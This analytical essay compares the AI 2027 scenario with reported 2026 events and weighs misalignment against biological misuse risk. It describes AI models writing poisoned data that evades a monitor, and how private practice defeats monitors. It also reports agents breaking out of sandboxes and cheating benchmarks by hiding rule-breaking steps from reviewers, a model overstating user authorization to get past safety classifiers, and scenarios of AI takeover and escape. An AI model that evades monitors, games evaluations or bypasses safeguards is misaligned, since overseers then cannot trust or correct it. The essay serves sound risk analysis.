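Agent-4 is dangerous mostly because it designs Agent-5. To do the same, a real model would have to influence its successor's training without the company's checks catching it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would still pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses, and the Claude model succeeded when given enough attempts.

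The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor. The monitor is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. To see how much practice matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 99% of attempts. A model that can try 300 times in private has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. If the first failure alerts a human who stops the model, the chance is 1%. So a company's safety depends less on how good the monitor is than on whether an AI doing research can practise against it unobserved. A company that lets AI build and test its monitors, as it might once research is automated, would give the AI that opportunity.

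The experiment also leaves out much of what Agent-4 does. Claude was following instructions and only had to make the smaller model misaligned in some way, whereas Agent-4 has to give a more capable model one particular goal. A badly behaved successor with random aims might be no use to the AI that corrupted it, and people would probably notice it more easily.

Screening has another weakness. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned training data with harmless examples can make the poison more effective, so a company couldn't assume that a small amount of bad data in a large set was safe. This result also comes from small models, including one with 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that it carries over to the largest models.

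Bad habits can also spread without training, as when the Claude agents picked up a refusal from a shared notebook. In the July incident, the agent that had started the main exchange of messages passed its research on cheating to another agent that had more time left. People can stop this kind of inheritance by deleting the notes, but they couldn't delete an aim that training had built into the next model's weights. That makes AI 2027's version worse, so it matters that nobody has yet seen it outside an experiment.

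### Reasons to expect alignment to keep up

People did find these problems. After discovering that Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported four such incidents and no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Four is reassuringly few, even if many of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do harm. However, an earlier search missed one of the four, which happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Claude also did the second stage of the search, on 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic was partly relying on the model it was investigating.

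Companies also changed their practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new safeguard that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen and alerts a human. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training, including Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until it had stricter requirements in place. It restarted one of the largest on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment. It also noted that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

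This is better than what OpenBrain does in the race ending, where the committee votes to continue. But the decision was also easier, because OpenAI could lose two weeks without its rivals pulling far ahead. If research went ten times faster, two weeks would equal 20 weeks of progress at the old pace, and a company would be much more reluctant to give them up.

The main reason for optimism is that AI can do alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and the best of these significantly reduced the problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), adds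 a test on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, while published methods for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as many. The trained model's alignment scores on the ten problems came close to those of the version that Anthropic released.

If this works more generally, faster AI research would also mean faster alignment research, and the order of events in AI 2027 would no longer follow. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on such a result. But people already know how to measure success on the ten problems, and Agent-4's defining feature is that it does well on such measurements. The automated researchers also tried to cheat. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some trained on imitations of the benchmark, and some hid a rule-breaking step to get an automated reviewer's approval. Anthropic also cautioned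 that nobody had tested whether the gains survive long training on other tasks. In AI 2027, this later training is what makes a well-behaved model misaligned, so the experiment does not test the point in dispute.

Astra's results are more directly encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, it got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flag count alone can't show that Astra behaved better, because Astra is also better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Monitors may therefore have missed more of its misbehaviour, and if they had caught only half as large a share, the number of flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. Such a large fall in the detection rate seems unlikely, because monitors can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better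 at staying within its authority.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano doubts that this will be enough. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent training on human ratings, and later ran safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, which the journalist Paul Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at about 50% if AI development continues as fast as possible.

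He gave more specific estimates a few days later on a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. The risk of takeover in that year, he said, is nearer to 10% than 1%, or significantly more than 10% if companies take no precautions that slow them much. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, dividing that last figure by one in three implies that people would lose control in well over 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrived. Patel adds that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence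 explosion.

Olle Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarizes Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In it, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company, copies itself out, and takes over internet infrastructure and then the government. The scenario combines the takeover from within in AI 2027 with an escape, which Lifland thought an AI wouldn't need. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, a thief could take the system during the explosion, and the company could no longer slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

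These are one expert's judgements, and he didn't derive them from a model that others could check. He argues partly that recent events look roughly like what one would expect shortly before a disaster. They do, but one would expect many of the same events if the problem were fixable, because models that pursue high scores will cheat either way. If incidents like July's were 90% likely in a world heading for a takeover and 60% likely in any other (both figures are invented), seeing them should raise a 10% estimate of takeover to only about 14%. The incidents would be much stronger evidence if agents had sabotaged safety research for their own ends, which few people would expect from a model that only pursues high scores.

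### An earlier crossover or a useful warning

All this happened before any company had fully automated its coding. The comparison in the previous section put Anthropic at roughly the stage of Agent-2 in late 2026. In AI 2027, Agent-2 is mostly aligned and never attacks anyone. Visible misbehaviour has therefore appeared earlier than in the scenario, although the automation of research is roughly on the scenario's schedule.

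This could mean that the crossover will also come early. If agents with no research judgement will break into another company to pass a test, a model's aims may become a serious danger before it is a superhuman researcher, or even a superhuman coder. Attention has already partly shifted to misalignment. OpenBrain's safety team turns to it in April 2027, after the superhuman coder arrives, while OpenAI stopped training runs over misbehaving agents in the summer of 2026. But the July agents were nowhere near capable of causing a catastrophe. They attacked one company for a few days and learned little about the scoring.

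The other reading is that people have had an early warning, which they do not get in AI 2027. In that scenario, hard evidence of deception appears only in September 2027, when the model is already running the company's research. Real companies got their warning at least a year earlier, from models they can still understand and switch off. Aschenbrenner's optimism relied on early, minor failures of this kind. Some fixes are simple, such as removing impossible tasks from tests, isolating agents better and punishing cheating more reliably.

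Either reading could be right, depending on what the fixes do. Training against misbehaviour may change a model's aims, or it may teach the model which behaviour gets noticed. OpenBrain's mistake in the race ending is to retrain Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear. To find out which has happened, a company would have to test the model in situations unlike those it trained on, and test it again after long training on other work. If later models are flagged less often while their reasoning also becomes less informative, each drop in flags will be weaker evidence that the models have improved.

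## Whether misuse stays contained while research is automated

Misalignment could keep getting worse without overtaking misuse if misuse got worse just as fast. In AI 2027, the models become steadily better at helping people do harm, but terrorists get little help from them because OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house, the model it sells resists jailbreaks, and terrorists never obtain the weights. By late 2026, real companies were selling models close to their best. Their safeguards against biological misuse seemed to be holding, with some lapses. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were only some months behind.

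### Models that stay in-house

OpenBrain says it is holding back Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but according to the AI Futures Project, its real reason is that it wants to concentrate on its own research. Misuse is therefore contained partly as a by-product of automating research. The more a model speeds up the company's research, the more the company loses by using chips to serve customers.

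The secrecy also shuts out people who might notice problems. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so the British don't hear about Agent-3. In August the White House gives close allies limited access to a few isolated copies, mostly to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

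Competition pushes companies toward release instead, as when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic does keep some models to itself. In August it disclosed one that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

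Selling Agent-3 as soon as it was ready might not have changed which danger came first, since terrorists would still have needed to get past its safeguards, but those safeguards would have had to prevent much more misuse.

### Which biological thresholds AI has reached

AI companies judge biological risk mainly by how much expertise the user needs and whether the weapon already exists. In a 2025 forum discussion of AI 2027, a forecaster matched the story's models to thresholds based on these criteria. The table shows these matches, the forecaster's own median dates, and Anthropic's position in late 2026. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's names for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

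| What AI can help with | Model in AI 2027 | Forecaster's date | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, for groups that have experts | Agent-1 (late 2025) | Already possible in 2025 | No separate threshold |
| Known weapons, for people with basic training | Agent-1 (late 2025) | Late 2025 | CB-1, treated as reached |
| New weapons, for experts | Agent-2 (January 2027) | Late 2026 | CB-2, not reached |
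| New weapons, for people with basic training | Agent-3 (March 2027) | Early 2028 | No separate threshold |

On this reading, AI 2027 reaches the worst misuse threshold in the same month that the superhuman coder appears, six months before Agent-4 turns against the company. The story's safeguards against misuse therefore have to be strongest when its safety team stops concentrating on them.

Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that it was hard to be fully confident the model had reached CB-1, but that it would treat the model as though it had. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology knowledge test on which experts averaged 0.22. OpenAI's safety framework has a similar pair of levels, called High and Critical.

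Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold at which it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The biologists who tested it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. It produced few new ideas, its plans were too optimistic and its strategic judgement was poor, and it often took an expert to catch its mistakes.

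These are much the same weaknesses that keep an AI that codes well from being a superhuman AI researcher. If better research judgement carries over from AI to biology, the advance that lets a model design its successor could also take that model past CB-2, and the dangers from misalignment and misuse would rise sharply at the same time. If it doesn't carry over, perhaps because biology needs slow laboratory work, the order in AI 2027 is more plausible.

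Expertise may already matter less than the ratings suggest. In another exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and had them plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those two teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

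Outsiders have questioned how well such tests would detect CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that on one genetics task the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the November model hadn't reached CB-2 either, but asked what result would have counted as reaching it. Graders thought the work participants did with that model in 16 hours would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz considered this a modest improvement and doubted the tests would catch a sudden leap in advance.

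### How much the risk from misuse might rise

The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe, defined as more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The biologists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 2.3% if AI could give non-experts substantial practical help. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 3%. Both groups expected the risk to grow about eightfold in that case, which is hard to reconcile with the invented example in the first section, where misuse risk stays flat.

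Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year, nearer to 10% than 1%, is higher than either. But it is one person's view of a different event, and Christiano has spent years working on misalignment, just as the biologists have spent years working on disease. A permanent loss of control would be far more harmful than an attack that kills 100,000 people. On these figures, misalignment may already be the greater danger, though someone who put the chance of takeover at 1% would consider such an attack more likely than a takeover.

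Anthropic rated the two dangers similarly. It called the risk of catastrophe from CB-1 abilities "low, but still not negligible" once its safeguards were in place, and it raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low because of the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. These ratings aren't probabilities, and two risks rated low could differ tenfold. Still, the misalignment rating rose before AI had automated the company's research, and it reached about the same level as the rating for a biological risk that Anthropic was working hard to contain.

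### How well the safeguards hold

Besides training its models to refuse, Anthropic uses separate AI systems called classifiers to monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and it can respond quickly when someone does. The classifiers matter because, in tests, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't check.

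Anthropic's safeguards have stopped some worrying requests. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) described cases that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, someone wanted help applying for funding for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists. A scientist who applies for a grant may not intend any harm, so it isn't clear that this was misuse. But the requests don't all come from amateurs, and nobody can count the ones that Anthropic missed.

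Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. The company disclosed this in the same August risk report in which it raised its misalignment rating. Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, but The Next Web thought the missing filters were more serious. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the number of chats is weak evidence of how many were dangerous. But the lapse shows that attention can move to misalignment while basic protection against misuse still needs work, as happens at OpenBrain in April.

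A misaligned model could weaken these safeguards too. During internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers to finish users' tasks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. The same behavior would be more dangerous if the user were a terrorist.

If someone jailbreaks a model on a company's servers, the company can block the method and close the account. AI 2027's forecast that misalignment becomes the main danger could still hold after a few such jailbreaks, provided nobody got enough help to cause a catastrophe in the meantime. If the model's weights have already spread, however, the company can't take them back.

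### How soon everyone has the same abilities

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security is good enough by mid-2026 to resist disloyal staff and the best criminal gangs, but not a determined state. That is a fair reason to expect China, rather than terrorists, to steal the weights. However, terrorists could still get weights that a developer publishes, and AI 2027 mentions an open-weight model in early 2026 that matches OpenBrain's previous public model, Agent-0.

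*AI 141 Give Us the Money*, from late 2025, discusses an index on which open models had trailed closed ones by only 3.5 months on average. The author thought the index was a poor measure of ability, so the true gap may have been longer.

Automated research would probably widen the gap, because the leading company would speed up and the others might not. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind OpenBrain at the start of January 2027 and keep to the old pace of progress. Agent-2 doubles OpenBrain's overall pace, so by the start of March, when the company has Agent-3, it has made another four months' worth of progress. The open-weight developers need ten months from the start of January to reach that level, so they get there in early November. If they started 3.5 months behind, they would get there in mid-August, and if they started a year behind, they would get there in May 2028.

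In AI 2027, people lose control of AI in December 2027. So if the gap in January were less than about seven months, terrorists could have a model as capable as Agent-3 before misalignment decided the outcome, and they could retrain it to remove its refusals. A slower intelligence explosion would make this more likely. AI 2027 says that events might go five times slower, which would stretch the nine months between Agent-3 and superintelligence to nearly four years. Safety researchers would benefit from the extra time, but the world would have to contain misuse for much longer.

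The calculation assumes that developers would publish such a model. The forecaster in the forum discussion hoped that even the most reckless companies would hesitate to do so. Developers might also remove the most dangerous knowledge before publishing. *Five Things* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and the company AE Studio had built an "off switch" for a model's knowledge of virology. For open-weight models, the usefulness of such a switch depends mainly on whether the knowledge stays off when someone tries to train it back in.

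### Attacks that need less skill

Some attackers already get help from AI. Ortutay reported Anthropic's warning that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Those who misused Anthropic's models included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. In July, *Five Things* reported that field research found that the jihadist group Boko Haram was using chatbots as battle tools. Containment has therefore partly failed, but Anthropic described only its most notable cases, which are weak evidence of how common such misuse is.

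None of this misuse caused a catastrophe, so it is mostly consistent with the order of events in AI 2027. In biology, though, an increase in familiar kinds of attack could be disastrous. If AI tripled the number of groups that attempted an attack and doubled each group's chance of success (invented numbers), the expected number of successful attacks would be six times as high, even if no group tried a new kind of attack. A company can recover from most cyberattacks and patch its software, but an outbreak could kill many people before anyone developed a vaccine.

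### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to the AI 2027 scenario in a July 2025 essay on his website, *My response to AI 2027*. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world that can cure both, he argues, should also be able to protect itself from a pathogen.

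He suggests cleaner indoor air, constant testing for infections and unknown viruses, and ways to strengthen the immune system. By his rough estimate, better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5. Multiplied, these give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in an unprotected population, so a factor of 18 would bring that down to one or fewer, but a factor of 10 would not. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures and that each works as well in combination as alone.

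Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity as well. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finding tool, the attacker will find many bugs, but if developers have it too, they can fix the bugs before releasing the software. He wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, to protect them against manipulation. He admits all this depends on local control of security, on defences that the leading AI can't hack, and on people still wanting to defend themselves.

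Buterin is writing about an attack by a superintelligence, but the same defences would probably work better against terrorists. If so, they would reduce the risk from misuse more than the risk from misalignment, and misalignment would become the main danger sooner, even though the world would be safer. Deterrence might have the opposite effect. Buterin thinks a powerful AI would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail, because it has a lot to lose, whereas a suicidal terrorist might not care.

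### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, argued roughly that defences are no use if a misaligned AI builds them. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence carried it out quickly, but he expected power to be too concentrated by then. He thought an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the aligned one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he thought that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than that.

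He also conceded that events would probably be messier than AI 2027's sudden bioweapon attack, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. He agreed that blanket opposition to open-weight models becomes riskier if Buterin is right. Buterin argues that defence becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so wide access to AI helps keep a balance. Wide access is the opposite of the containment that AI 2027's order of events depends on, because terrorists would get the same open models.

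Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed most clearly about whether to protect potential victims or stop attackers. Buterin preferred protection, because an AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and use it for its own ends. Kokotajlo replied that societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thought it might be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones were not.

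In the same discussion, Tom Davidson argued that six months might not matter much, because factories and other infrastructure take years to build. He also doubted that a misaligned AI could safely hold back on defensive research, because human experts could list promising ideas themselves, and if the AI had missed a good one, the company could become suspicious and retrain it. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that the staff would never agree on whether this was sinister. The company in his scenario also trusts its AI and worries more about China and terrorists, so fear of misuse would help the AI keep that trust.

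Installing defences before AI takes over the research would avoid much of this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would install many, pointing out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to invest massively in defences in advance. *Five Things* reported that the biosecurity group SecureBio was urging policymakers in July 2026 to prepare for a "Bio Mythos" moment, apparently a leap in biology like the one Mythos brought in hacking.

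The safeguards against misuse also hinder this work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic wants to give more biologists access to its best models. Each laboratory it approves could help develop vaccines and better tests, but would also increase the number of people who can use those models without the strictest safeguards.
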